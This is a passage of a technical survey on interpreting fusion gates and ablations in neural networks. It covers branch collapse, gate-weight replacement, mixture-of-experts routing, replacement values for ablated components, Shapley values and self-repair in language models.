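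Unequal use of the inputs does not always make predictions worse. The ordinary gesture network was 79.8% accurate, and the best network with one input was 77.6% accurate. The harm was much greater in an artificial task that paired a coloured image and a grey image of each digit. Colour was a strong clue to the digit in the training data but not in the evaluation data. The joint network scored 45.3%, while a network given only the grey images scored 99.1%. When Wu and colleagues sped up learning from whichever input lagged, the joint network reached 91.0%.

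### An unused branch in a heart-sound classifier

Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026), in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, studied a network that concatenates its branches' features. Their results are relevant to the claim that a network that predicts well must be using all its branches. Because the network has no gate, the results can't show whether gate weights measure contribution.

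The network is a reimplementation of AudioFuse, which classifies heart recordings as normal or abnormal. A convolutional branch takes the waveform, and a transformer branch takes a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. The transformer branch has 72.1% of the parameters. Khan and colleagues trained the network from scratch with ten random seeds on PhysioNet/CinC 2016, a collection of 3,240 recordings. They diagnose "branch collapse" only if a branch meets all three criteria in the table. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

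| Test | Criterion | Spectrogram branch |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Setting the branch's input to zero changes the network's AUC by less than 0.01 and by less than the standard deviation between seeds | −0.00005 |
| Probe | A linear classifier on the branch's features has an AUC no more than 0.04 above one on an untrained copy | 0.7995 against 0.7903 |
| Standalone training | The same branch trained alone reaches an AUC of at least 0.80 | 0.9303 |

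The first and third results come from the held-out test set and the second from validation data. When Khan and colleagues deleted the waveform input instead, leaving only the spectrogram, the jointly trained network had a test AUC of 0.4868, slightly worse than guessing. The spectrogram branch had learned the task well when trained alone.

Retraining without this branch also had almost no effect. A network trained on the waveform alone had an AUC of 0.9409, compared with 0.9412 for the fused network. As in the earlier example of overlapping layers, a branch can do well alone and still add almost nothing to a fused network.

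The deletion test alone can't show whether a branch has learned nothing or has useful features that the later layers ignore, so the probe tests the features directly. Random features from an untrained copy of the branch gave an AUC of 0.79, so the jointly trained branch's 0.80 is not good evidence that it learned something. The difference between the two was 0.0092, with a 95% interval from −0.0139 to 0.0324, while the features of the branch trained alone scored 0.9164. A linear classifier can miss information that a nonlinear one would find, so the probe doesn't prove that joint training taught the branch nothing.

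Khan and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations. Replacing missing features with zeros may produce unusual outputs if the network was never trained on such inputs, so they tried using the features' training-set average and features from other recordings instead. The spectrogram branch alone still scored close to 0.5. They had also trained the standalone branch with different settings from the fused network, such as a lower learning rate. Training the fused network with those settings only narrowed the gap between the two from 0.4349 to 0.4304 on validation data.

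### What decides which branch collapses

Khan and colleagues found that over the first two passes through the data, the waveform branch's parameters changed 8.3 times as much as the spectrogram branch's, relative to their size. The spectrogram branch never recovered, and its AUC by itself never exceeded 0.696 in any of the ten runs.

This fits the idea that a branch that learns quickly leaves only weak gradients for a slower one, but weak gradients may not be the whole cause. Peng and colleagues derived their result for plain gradient descent, whereas Khan and colleagues used AdamW, which scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients and so partly compensates for small ones. Peng and colleagues' remedy also had little effect here. In a version of the network with a linear output layer, it raised the spectrogram-only AUC from 0.5475 to just 0.6076.

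When Khan and colleagues started the fused network from branches they had trained separately, the validation AUC from the spectrogram alone rose from 0.5011 to 0.8964. Freezing the branches at first and lowering their learning rate as well brought it to 0.9339. Although the network could now use the spectrogram branch, its AUC with all branches rose by less than 0.01, and averaging the predictions of two separately trained branches worked about as well.

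Khan and colleagues also tested whether convolutional branches dominate transformer branches whatever the inputs contain. They added an artificial clue about the label to one input at a time and trained new networks each time. On PhysioNet, the waveform branch remained dominant when the spectrogram contained a clue that could predict the label with an AUC of 0.825. Clues with AUCs of 0.966 and 0.995, which are more informative than the recordings themselves, made the spectrogram branch dominant in every run. The dominant branch therefore depended on which input had the stronger signal, although each condition had only three runs.

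### Where Khan and colleagues withheld the diagnosis

On ICBHI 2017, a dataset of lung sounds, each branch, trained alone, had an AUC within 0.01 of the 0.634 scored by a classifier based on conventional audio features. These results don't show that either branch learned much from its input, so the third test failed.

The result on CirCor DigiScope, a set of heart recordings with and without murmurs, is less clear. Before the experiment, Khan and colleagues required the spectrogram branch, when trained alone, to beat the conventional classifier by at least 0.05. On validation data it won by 0.0477, narrowly missing this criterion, though it met the other two. Khan and colleagues therefore withheld the diagnosis, but the fused network still made little use of the branch, which scored 0.5638 on the test set inside the network and 0.7169 when trained alone.

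The evidence for collapse therefore comes from one dataset and one type of network. PhysioNet has no patient identifiers, so recordings from the same person may appear in both the training and test sets. A recording's hospital collection alone also predicts its label with an AUC of 0.7871. Khan and colleagues compared networks on identical recordings for this reason. They added the 0.01 deletion limit after the experiments, but the branch would have met the criterion without it.

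The original AudioFuse paper also reported a benefit from fusion, with an AUC of 0.8608 for the full network compared with 0.8066 and 0.8223 for its two branches individually. Khan and colleagues couldn't determine why their version lacked this benefit. The original network may well have used both branches, so the result from their version doesn't show that fusion networks usually have an unused branch.

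### Unequal use in a gated network

Gated networks can also depend on their branches unequally, as Wang and Shang's film classifier does. A second example is the surgical simulation network in *SurgFormer* (Shahbazi, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), which was trained to predict how an organ deforms when a surgeon's tool pushes or pulls it.

The network represents the organ as a mesh of connected points. Each block has up to three branches. The local branch combines information from neighbouring points, the global branch uses attention across the whole mesh, and the feedforward branch processes each point separately. A softmax gate computes separate weights for every point and channel. The table shows the error after removing each branch and a score for how well the network captures the deformation (higher is better).

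| Network | Error | Increase in error | Deformation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All branches | 0.018 | – | 97.21 |
| Without feedforward | 0.020 | 11% | 96.41 |
| Without global | 0.022 | 22% | 94.36 |
| Without local | 0.026 | 44% | 93.84 |

The local branch matters most by both measures, but its lead over the global branch is uncertain. The paper reports the deformation score without the global branch as 95.68 in the text but 94.36 in the table. If the table is right, removing the global branch lowers this score almost as much as removing the local one. Shahbazi and colleagues also don't state whether they retrained the network after each removal, so the losses could come from the removal or from retraining.

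They found that the gate weights the branches differently at different depths, and took this as support for learned weights over equal ones. Equal weights raised the error to 0.021. Each removal takes a branch out of the whole network, so the removal results don't test the weights at each depth. A local branch with a small weight in one block may still be essential in another. The global branch is also left out of the finest levels of the mesh to save computation. The gate there divides the weight between the other two branches, so averaging over all levels would understate the global branch's weight where it is present.

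The existing results show that the branches are not equally important to the network as a whole, but not whether the gate weights rank them correctly. Testing this directly would require removing one branch at one level at a time and comparing the effect with the branch's gate weights at that level.

### Weights computed from measured contributions

Some methods calculate fusion weights from a measure of contribution. The relation between weight and contribution is then known, but an input that contributes less may get a larger weight.

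Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, designed their weights to correct a network's reliance on inputs that are easy to learn from. They drop each input in turn and add up the absolute changes in the logits. Scaling these sums to add up to 2 gives each input a dependency $\alpha$. A second part of the network estimates the noise $\rho$ in each input. The weights for audio and vision then satisfy

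$$\frac{w_a}{w_v} = \frac{\rho_v\, \alpha_v}{\rho_a\, \alpha_a},$$

so an input gets less weight if it is noisy or if the network already depends on it heavily.

On CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express emotions, the dependency was 1.6 for audio and 0.4 for vision. If the noise estimates are equal, the formula weights audio at 0.2 and vision at 0.8. Reading these weights as contributions would rank vision above audio, the reverse of the measured order. Multiplying each weight by its dependency gives 0.32 for both inputs, so the weights would cancel the imbalance if the dependencies stayed the same after reweighting.

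The dependency measure counts any change in the logits, even one that raises them all equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also doesn't distinguish changes that help the prediction from changes that harm it.

Wei and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and tested the result with noise in half of the samples. Removing the dependency correction lowered accuracy on CREMA-D the most, from 67.53% to 64.10%. On the other two datasets, removing the noise estimator lowered accuracy more, although the paper presents the CREMA-D result as the general pattern. The correction improved accuracy on all three datasets, by between 1 and 3.4 points, which suggests that inverse weights can be useful even though they would be misleading as explanations.

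Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, took the opposite approach and favoured inputs that contribute more. They measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell without an input, multiplied this by an estimate of how much the input could still improve, and put the results through a softmax. The resulting numbers sum to one, like gate weights, but they scale the gradients during training rather than the branches' outputs, so they are not shares of the prediction.

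Gate weights can also be based on feature attributions. In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) trained seven separate classifiers on text, voice, face and every combination of them. The classifiers are sets of decision trees, not neural networks, but a softmax gate mixes their predicted probabilities. The gate's scores come from SHAP values, which divide a classifier's output among its input features. A classifier gets a larger weight when its SHAP values for an example are larger in absolute terms.

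The result depends on how the gate combines each expert's SHAP values into one score. Suppose the absolute values add up to 3 for the text expert, which has 768 features, and to 6 for the expert with all three inputs, which has 2,048. The averages are 0.0039 and 0.0029, so averaging reverses the experts' order. The averages are so close that a softmax with a temperature of 0.7 gives both experts a weight of about 0.5. With the sums and a temperature of 1.5, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88.

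The same thing happened in the experiments on MELD, a set of utterances labelled with seven emotions. With averages, the scale of the scores made the seven weights nearly equal, with an entropy of 1.9454 against a maximum of 1.9459. With sums, the entropy was 0.3912, and the expert with all three inputs had the largest weight for every test utterance. In the main comparison, the nearly equal weights gave a weighted F1 score of 0.571, lower than the 0.594 of the text expert alone, while the concentrated weights gave 0.598.

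Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar also changed which experts were in the mixture, using sums in each case.

| Experts in the mixture | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Text, voice and face separately | 0.5736 |
| These three and voice–face | 0.4571 |
| These three and text–face | 0.5870 |
| These three and text–voice | 0.5924 |
| These three and the expert with all inputs | 0.6013 |
| These three and all the two-input experts | 0.5972 |
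| All seven | 0.5983 |

For every utterance, the gate gives the largest weight to the expert that receives all inputs, but removing that expert from the full set lowers the score by only 0.0011. The two-input experts evidently supply most of the same information. When they are absent, including the same expert raises the score by 0.0277. The weight measures the expert's share of the mixed probability, not how much worse the predictions would be without it.

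Adding the voice–face expert to the three single-input experts lowers the score by more than 0.11, probably because it has more features than any of them, so the sum of its SHAP values tends to be large and the gate gives it too much weight. SHAP values explain how a classifier arrived at its output, whether or not the output is right. Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar concluded that attributions are not automatically a reliable basis for gate weights, and that most of the improvement came from adding experts with several inputs, not from adapting the weights to each utterance.

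## Replacing the gate and keeping the components

Gate replacement keeps all the components of a fusion network but substitutes other weights for the ones the gate gives them. This tests whether the network needs those particular weights, whereas removing a branch only tests whether it needs that branch's output.

A network may depend on its components without depending on its gate. Suppose a gate gives each of two components a weight of 0.5 for every input, and removing either component ruins the prediction. Replacing the weights with their averages over all inputs would still change nothing, because the weights never vary.

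### What each substitute tests

| Substitute weights | What they keep from the gate | What a loss of performance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set mean | Each component's average weight | The network needs weights that vary between inputs |
| Equal weights | Nothing | The network needs unequal weights, either on average or for particular inputs |
| Weights from another input | The combinations of weights that the gate produces | The weights have to suit the input |
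| Random weights | Nothing | The network needs something about the gate's weights, but the test doesn't show what |

Testing several substitutes on the same network can show how much different properties of the gate contribute to accuracy. If a classifier's accuracy is 90% with its own gate, 88% with mean weights and 80% with equal weights, then varying the weights between inputs adds 2 points and the fixed preference for some components adds another 8.

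Mean weights can combine components in a way the network never encountered in training. The gate that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so using the mean blends two outputs that the network never combined. Later layers might fail only because this blend is unfamiliar. Weights from another input avoid this problem because the gate does produce those combinations.

### Two gates with similar average weights

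*Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that a gate adjusts its weights to the quality of each patient's images. The networks in the study outline prostate tumours using three kinds of MRI image: T2-weighted (T2W) and two kinds of diffusion image (HBV and ADC). A separate stream of layers processes each kind, and a softmax gate gives each stream one weight per patient. The combined features go to a larger network, the backbone. The backbone is either nnU-Net, which is convolutional, or Mamba, which processes its input as a sequence.

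They trained 15 gated networks with each backbone on 1,500 scans, 404 of them from patients with clinically significant cancer. They then replaced each patient's weights with the training-set mean. The Ranking Score in the table averages two measures of how well a network detects tumours, and Dice measures how closely the predicted outline overlaps the true one. Both have a maximum of 1.

| | nnU-Net | Mamba |
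|---|---|---|
| Average weights (T2W, HBV, ADC) | 0.52, 0.26, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of the weights across patients | 0.0033 | 0.0365 |
| Loss of Ranking Score with mean weights | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Loss of Dice with mean weights | 0.000 | 0.043 |

Mamba and nnU-Net have similar average weights, but Mamba's vary 11 times as much between patients. Even the least variable Mamba gate varied five times as much as the most variable nnU-Net gate. Replacing the gate's weights with their means lowered Dice in all 15 Mamba networks. The drop in Ranking Score was less consistent across networks, with a standard deviation of 0.038. A Mamba weight typically differs from its average by only about 0.04, so fairly small adjustments for each patient were enough to affect the outlines.

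The average weights alone therefore don't show that one gate is practically static and the other is not. The replacement shows that nnU-Net doesn't need weights that vary between patients. It may still need all three kinds of image, and it may need the particular weights of 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22, since Shu and colleagues did not try equal weights. T2W has the largest weight with both backbones, although the paper describes the diffusion images as carrying the dominant signal of significant cancer.

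Shu and colleagues concluded that the Mamba gates adjust to image quality. The replacement shows that the variation is useful, but it doesn't show what causes it. The gates might respond to anatomy or scanner type instead. The replacement also left in place a second gate, which rescales the features after the network combines the three streams, so even the nnU-Net networks could still adjust their features to each patient.

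### Choosing experts and weighting them

A top-k router both chooses the experts and weights their outputs. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) replaces these two functions separately in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 40 layers of 256 experts each. The model's router picks eight experts per layer for each token and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Every version in the table runs eight experts, so the differences between them don't come from the amount of computation.

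| Change to the router | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 2.59 |
| Same experts, equal weights | 9.95 (+49.7%) | 3.11 (+20.3%) |
| Experts sampled with the router's probabilities | 27.22 (+310%) | 6.09 (+135%) |
| Experts chosen uniformly at random | 117.39 (+1,667%) | 18.69 (+623%) |

The choice of experts matters more than their weights. On Wikipedia text, equal weights raise the loss by 0.40 nats and sampling raises it by 1.41, about 3.5 times as much. Chen and Yao estimated a ratio of about six from the percentage changes in perplexity, but perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which exaggerates the ratio. The weights still matter a good deal, because an increase of 0.40 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by 0.67.

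Sampling also replaces most of the experts, with some preference for those with higher router probabilities. The eight most probable experts together have only 18% of the router's probability, so a sample of eight would usually include just one or two of them. A preliminary experiment on a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, gave the same order, with increases of 34.4%, 218% and 2,436%.

These increases are compatible with the small effects that Engmann and colleagues found when they removed single experts. When one expert is removed from one layer, the others can make up for it, whereas Chen and Yao's substitutions apparently affect every layer at once. The substitutions also test the router's choices and weights as a whole, so they don't show that an expert with a larger weight contributes more than one with a smaller weight.

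Chen and Yao also changed the sum of the weights but kept their proportions the same. They ran the top six experts and divided each one's probability by the combined probability of a larger group of experts. They measured the effect on MMLU, where the unchanged model scored 81.65%.

| Group whose probability forms the divisor | Average total of the six weights | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 6 experts | 1 | 79.05% |
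| Top 16 experts | 0.59 | 82.40% |
| All 256 experts | about 0.16 | 54.20% |

The six experts' shares of the weight are the same in every row, yet the score varies by 28 points. The total matters because each layer adds the weighted sum to a shared expert's output and to the running state from earlier layers. The same adjustment made it possible to run only four experts per token. With weights that summed to one, the score fell to 77.00%, but dividing the weights by the total probability of the top 16 experts gave 81.30%. A test that substitutes weights in such a model therefore needs to keep their total the same to separate the effect of proportion from the effect of size.

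### Training with equal, fixed or random weights

An experimenter can also train a network with substitute weights from the start, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with equal attention weights. This tests whether a network can learn the task without a learned gate, rather than whether a trained network depends on the gate it learned.

*SurgFormer* may be an example of this. Using equal weights raised the error from 0.018 to 0.021 and lowered the deformation score from 97.21 to 96.02. The version with equal weights has 5.9 million parameters and the full network has 6.5 million, which suggests that Shahbazi and colleagues built that version without a gate, but they don't say whether they trained it separately. The error rose by 17%, which is more than when they removed the feedforward branch but less than when they removed the global or the local branch.

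Shahbazi and colleagues credited the improvement from the learned gate to adaptive weighting, but fixed weights that differ between branches might have done just as well. Testing a version with mean weights for each branch and level would show how much of the improvement comes from adjusting the weights to each point of the organ.

Researchers have tried fixed routers in language models for several years. *Hash Layers* (Roller et al., 2021) used a hash function, a fixed rule that involves no learning, to assign tokens to experts. Aquino-Michaels (2026) reports in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* that hash routing matched the performance of learned routing.

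Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) made a similar comparison in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, using small language models of 76 to 85 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 1,024 tiny experts. Their main router turned a token's state into a vector of 64 numbers and selected the 12 experts whose vectors pointed in the most similar directions. In one version, they set the router's parameters at random and never trained them. In another, a fixed rule assigned experts according to the token's position in the text.

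| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Learned linear router | 32.76 |
| Learned similarity router | 33.93 |
| No experts, same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Random similarity router, never trained | 35.03 |
| Fixed rule based on position | 36.04 |

The random router raised the loss by about 0.03 nats compared with the learned similarity router, and the fixed rule raised it by 0.06. Choosing random experts in the trained Qwen model raised it by 2.87 nats. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but model size alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

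But the results don't show that routing is unimportant. Both networks with untrained routers did worse than a network without experts that used the same amount of computation per token. In these small models, even the learned similarity router improved only slightly on that network, so there was little improvement to lose by using a poor router. Most of the figures also come from a single training run. Over three runs, the learned similarity router averaged 34.22, which is closer to the random router's 35.03 than the figure in the table is.

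A random router also differs from random choice because it sends similar states to the same experts every time, so the experts can specialise. The rest of the network can also learn to produce states that the random router sends to suitable experts. The rule based on position allows much less of this because it ignores what the token is, and its perplexity was higher than the random router's.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also found that the learned linear router did better than the similarity router partly because it has 5.3 times as many parameters. A similarity router about the size of the linear one reached 33.14, which closed two thirds of the gap.

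### Why a trained model may need a gate that training could do without

Suppose a company assigns phone extensions to its staff at random. If someone rewires the switchboard a year later, callers reach the wrong people. But any other assignment would have worked just as well from the start.

Experts learn to process the tokens that the router sends them. If a trained router sends nouns to one expert and verbs to another, swapping the experts would send each token to one that never learned to process it. If the router had made the opposite assignment from the start of training, the experts would have learned each other's roles and the model would predict just as well. A router that mixed nouns and verbs arbitrarily might do worse, because each expert would have to learn both, but large experts could partly compensate.

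The two experiments therefore differ in the same way as a component's removal effect and retraining effect. Replacing the gate weights in a trained model measures how much that model depends on its gate, while training with the replacement weights measures how much a learned gate improves the result when the rest of the network can adjust to not having one.

Shu and colleagues trained their gated Mamba prostate networks with modality dropout, which hides one kind of image at random. These networks had an average Ranking Score of 0.672, which fell by 0.036 when mean weights were substituted. Mamba networks trained with modality dropout but no gate scored 0.671. That figure comes from one random seed instead of three, but it suggests that Mamba did not need a gate to reach this score, even though the finished gated networks depended on theirs. With nnU-Net, the networks without a gate scored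 higher, at 0.729 compared with 0.700.

Ternovtsii and Bilak found a similar pattern in a network that chooses experts three times in each layer, updating the token's state after each choice. About 97% of the choices stayed the same from one step to the next. Yet when they made the trained network keep its first choice for all three steps, its perplexity rose from 34.62 to 37.26. A network trained to choose only once had a perplexity of 33.93, so good predictions didn't require repeated choices, even though the first network depended on them.

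Aquino-Michaels studied how much the rest of a model adapts to gates that determine how much each token attends to the others. The experiments compared learned gates with random ones in the 28-layer model Qwen3-1.7B, while increasing the number of layers whose attention parameters could also train.

| Layers that could adapt | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
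| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

As more layers could adapt, the model with random gates improved greatly, while the model with learned gates hardly changed. This is good evidence that other parameters can compensate for a poor gate, although a sizeable difference between the two models remained when eight layers could adapt.

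A second experiment used a model with 31 million parameters, about 80 times as many as its gates. With the model frozen, learned gates gave a perplexity of 37.29 and random gates 46.86. When the model and the gates trained together, the figures were 48.73 and 49.83. Aquino-Michaels takes the smaller difference as evidence of adaptation. But both results got worse, and the difference shrank because the result with learned gates worsened much more. Joint training may have failed to produce good gates.

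The same model also adapted to its training gates, which could reduce a token's influence gradually. When Aquino-Michaels replaced them with gates that either kept a token or removed it completely, perplexity rose to 601.6, compared with 48.6 for an ordinary model with the same kind of gates. Yet the new gates were almost as accurate at picking the tokens with the most attention as those in the ordinary model. A large drop in performance after gate replacement can therefore mean that the new weights are unlike any the model encountered in training, even if they pick out the right components.

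### Gates that respond to a missing input

Researchers can also remove an input and observe how the gate's weights change. Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues (2026) did this in *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* with a network that judges sentiment in Chinese film and television clips from the transcript, sound and picture. Its gates control how much sound and picture information the network adds to a language model's internal state. The gates use a separate sigmoid for each coordinate, so one can open without another closing.

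When Filippakopoulos and colleagues removed the picture from all the test clips, the gates on visual information closed further and the gates on sound opened, mostly in the earlier layers. No term in the training loss directly rewarded this. They concluded that the gates regulate each type of input separately and shift the network towards the sound when the picture is missing.

The change in the sound gates is hard to explain from the paper's description of the network. Each sound gate computes its values from vectors that receive information from the transcript and the sound but not the picture, so removing the picture should not change the sound gates. Either the network differs from its description or the removal changed something else.

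The visual gates could well change when a picture is missing, but that change does not measure how much the picture contributes when it is present. If later layers don't use the output of the picture branch, the branch's weight can fall from 0.5 to 0.1 without affecting the prediction.

A gate's response to a missing image can be useful without measuring how much that image contributes. In the prostate networks, a missing image produces a stream of zeros, which adds nothing to the sum, but the softmax still gives it some weight. With nnU-Net's average weights, a missing HBV image leaves the other two streams with a total weight of 0.74. A gate that moved the remaining 0.26 to them would restore the total to 1, whether the HBV image normally decides the diagnosis or hardly affects it.

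Shu and colleagues found that Mamba networks with the gate and modality dropout scored 0.070 higher than plain ones when the HBV image was missing, and 0.034 higher when the ADC image was missing. They saw this as consistent with the gate adapting to the available images. But the plain networks had no modality dropout, so the improvement may come from training with missing images rather than from the gate.

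Filippakopoulos and colleagues give no accuracy for the clips without the picture, so their test can't show whether the shift in the gates helped. On complete clips, they report 83.98% accuracy for a version of the network without the gates that shifted, which act on incoming sound and picture information, and 84.30% for the full network.

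## What ablation can and cannot establish

An experimenter who removes a component from a network has to replace its output with some value, and the choice of value can affect the measured loss more than the component does. Even with a well-chosen value, removing components one at a time can miss those that duplicate each other, and averaging over many inputs can hide a component that matters for only a few.

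### Four replacement values

Suppose a component outputs 10 for half of the inputs and 12 for the other half. The next layer subtracts 11, so the network outputs −1 or 1. The table shows how four replacements change that output.

| Replacement | Question it addresses | Average squared change | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component is switched off? | 122 | The later layers may never have received a zero there |
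| Mean (11) | What does the variation between inputs add? | 1 | The mean may be a value the component never outputs |
| Value from another input (10 or 12) | What happens if the output doesn't match the input? | 2 | It gives later layers false information |
| Optimised constant (11) | How well can the network do without information from the component? | 1 | It takes a search, and the result depends on the dataset |

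Zero ablation has by far the largest effect because it removes the component's constant part as well as its variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates an attention head's output into these two parts but still uses zero ablation, to test what happens when a group of heads is completely off. That is reasonable for an engineer who plans to delete a component, but the figure of 122 reveals very little about how well the component distinguishes inputs.

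During training, the next layer in this example received only 10 or 12. Replacing that input with zero makes the network output −11, which it never did before, and any further layers would have to process that new value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because nothing in training makes it neutral.

How much the choice between zero and the mean matters depends on the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) set the units most involved in various grammatical tasks to zero and then to their mean. In five families of language models, including Llama and Mistral, the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The units in these models have averages very close to zero. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. An experimenter can check the averages before deciding whether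 zero is a sensible choice.

Setting a gate weight to zero is less unusual in a mixture-of-experts layer, where every unselected expert already adds nothing to the sum. But unless the remaining weights are rescaled, they add up to less than usual, and Chen and Yao's experiments showed that a change in the total can matter a great deal.

Replacing a component's output with its output for another input gives later layers the kind of values they normally receive, but it disturbs the network more than using the mean does. The difference between two independent outputs has twice the variance of one output's difference from the mean, so it is typically $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested both methods on the 12 blocks of an image classifier, using 50,000 images. Values from other images did significantly more damage than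 the mean in seven blocks and significantly less in none. The two methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

Replacing a component's output with its mean can also change a network's output even when the component supplies no useful information. Suppose the component outputs either 10 or 12, with a mean of 11, and the next layer subtracts 11 and squares the result. The network outputs 1 in both cases. Replacing the component's output with 11 changes the network's output to 0, while replacing it with 10 leaves the network's output at 1.

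Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed searching for the best constant. If $M(x; a)$ is the network's prediction for input $x$ with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the distance from the original prediction $M(x)$, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\big].$$

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the values it might take, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best value. Li and Janson call removing information about the input "deletion" and the harm from misleading later layers "spoofing". Any loss beyond that of the best constant is spoofing, because the constant already contains no information about the input.

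Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss from replacing its value with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss from replacing it with zero, 33.0% of the loss from using the mean, and 17.7% of the loss from using its value on another input. Most of the loss under the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value. Li and Janson also used values from the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information but keeps everything else realistic. The resulting ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking by the best constant and 0.590 with the ranking by zero.

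The search for the best constant usually starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. The *MIB* (2025) benchmark allows up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate data no longer improves. The resulting constant is fitted to one task and may not suit another. Later layers may still treat it as weak evidence about the input, as Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component's output never varies, the best constant is that same output, so the measured effect is zero even if deleting the component would ruin every prediction.

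Each method has a fault, so agreement between several is more convincing than a result from one. The checks by Khan and colleagues on their heart-sound branch are an example.

### Components that can replace each other

Removing components one at a time fails to show their contribution when either of two components can do the whole job. Suppose two components are identical, and the gate gives all the weight to whichever remains when one is removed. Accuracy stays at 1.0 if either one is removed, but falls to 0.5, the level of guessing, if both are. Someone who tested only single removals could wrongly conclude that neither component matters.

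The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives credit to both. Write $v(S)$ for the accuracy when only the components in the set $S$ are present. The experimenter adds the components one by one in every possible order, and component $i$ gets the average of what it adds when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

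where $N$ is the set of all $n$ components. With two components there are two orders. Component 1 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac12(1.0 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1.0 - 1.0) = 0.25$. Component 2 also gets 0.25, and together the values account for the full improvement of 0.5 over guessing.

However, the same values can describe networks that respond very differently to a removal.

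| Network | Accuracy with neither | With either one | With both | Loss from removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both are necessary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An engineer can safely delete one component from the first network but not from the third, and the Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases. They are useful for dividing credit, but deciding what to delete requires the removal effects themselves. Computing exact Shapley values also requires testing every subset of experts. Eight experts have 256 subsets, but 64 have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, so for larger networks researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of orders.

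A less compute-intensive way to find substitutes is to remove the main components first and then see which others have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for the same kind of sentence that Li and Janson used. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, of which three are mainly responsible for copying the name and eight are known backups. Ranking the other 141 heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, as an ordinary ablation study would, hardly separated the backups from the rest, with an AUC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the three main heads were removed gave an AUC of 0.94.

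### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also change what they compute in response to a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters completing 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a person played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output for other statements.

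One study compared two effects of removing a layer on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is the loss of what the layer itself adds to that logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when later layers are free to respond. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer might also disrupt later ones, but it was usually smaller. For middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that had added 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

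Part of the response came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from feedforward layers that opposed the answer less than before. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts during training, so earlier exposure to missing parts can't explain the result.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by 0.2 without it, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded what the head had added, so ablating the head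 raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair involves no other component taking over. The final normalisation divides the model's state by its size $S$. If removing a head reduces the size to $S'$, every other contribution grows, and the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}},$$

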